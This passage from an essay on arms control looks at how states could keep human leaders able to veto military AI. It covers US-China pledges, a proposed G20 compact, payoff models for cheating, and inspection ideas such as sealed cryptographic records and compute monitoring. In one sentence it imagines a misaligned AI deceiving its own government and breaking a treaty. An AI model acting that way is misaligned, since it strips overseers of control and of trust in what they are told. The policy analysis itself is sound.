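All these measures would be easier to keep if rivals adopted them too. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the nuclear language in the US defence act to this shared position. The two presidents' affirmation was a political statement, not a treaty, and provided for no inspections. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it.

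Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons and is much closer to the decisions at issue here.

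It is also much vaguer. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The wording Bessent reported would permit full deference, because a leader who follows the AI every time is still "involved".

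The United States and China have been slow to set up a more practical measure, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They agreed to it in September, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operating and that communication still depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly.

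On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The compact would help preserve vetoes only if governments applied it to their armed forces, and they usually prefer to keep military matters secret.

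Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best form of arms control might be for each state to insist that its adversary keep humans in charge of its forces. Rivals might agree to this because neither would have to trust the humans on the other side, only consider them less dangerous than autonomous systems that pursued military objectives without compassion. The agreement would also be easier to defend at home, because a government could present it as a limit on the enemy.

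The earlier war over a prize shows how much policing such an agreement would need. Each state got 5 if both kept their vetoes and 3.8 if both gave them up. A state that secretly gave up its veto would get 5.2, but if its rival found out in time and did the same, both would get 3.8. The cheating state would gain 0.2 if undetected and lose 1.2 if caught, so it would benefit on average only if the chance of being caught was below one in seven.

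Those figures assume that a state that defers to its AI does an expected harm of 0.8 to itself and 0.4 to its rival. If leaders thought AI was safer and put these harms at 0.2 and 0.1, they would expect to gain by cheating unless the chance of discovery was above 73 percent. So weak inspections could be enough for governments that fear their own AI, but more confident governments would need very good ones.

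An agreement might work even without proof of compliance. In the ten-engagement game, a leader could want to keep the veto unless they thought the chance that the rival deferred to its AI was above about 35 percent. A pledge that reduced both leaders' suspicion from 40 to 30 percent would then lead both to keep their vetoes.

### What inspectors could check

A treaty protecting vetoes would be harder to verify than one limiting missiles, which inspectors can count. It would have to protect a leader's willingness to refuse the AI's advice, which might go unused for years even if it were real. The software is also easy to copy and changes quickly, so an inspector who approved a model in March could find a different one in use by April. Governments would be reluctant to show a rival the AI's advice and the leader's replies, even if they had nothing to hide about the veto, because these records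 could reveal war plans.

Fujimoto and Benz see a discouraging precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a formal verification system despite decades of negotiation. In biology, as in AI, private companies do much of the relevant work, many people have the skills, and most of the research has peaceful uses. A misaligned AI would add another problem, because it could deceive its own government and break an agreement that the government had signed in good faith.

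Some of the safeguards that make a veto possible are easier to inspect than the veto itself. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Inspectors could check, for example, that no AI was directly connected to a launch system and that each launch needed codes from two people. For larger decisions, states could agree on a minimum time for review and let foreign observers watch an exercise in which leaders rejected the AI's plan. A government could fake the rejection, but it would at least have to maintain the procedure and people who knew how to use it.

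States could also keep sealed records. Each time the AI made a recommendation and the leader replied, the government would give its rival a short cryptographic fingerprint of the exchange, which revealed nothing about the contents. Years later the government could open selected records, and the rival could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered them. The rival would learn how often the leader had refused, but not what the leader would do next time.

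Fujimoto and Benz propose using tamper-resistant equipment to monitor how much computing power each country uses for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but researchers still have to test this. Such monitoring might limit how capable an AI adviser became, but it couldn't show whether anyone ever rejected the adviser's recommendations.

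They also acknowledge that it may be too early for full arms control on AI, and they point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents would be one such measure. Its first serious test might be an accident that looked like an attack. The government responsible would have to convince its rival that it hadn't meant to attack and that it could prevent another accident, perhaps before its own engineers understood what the AI had done.
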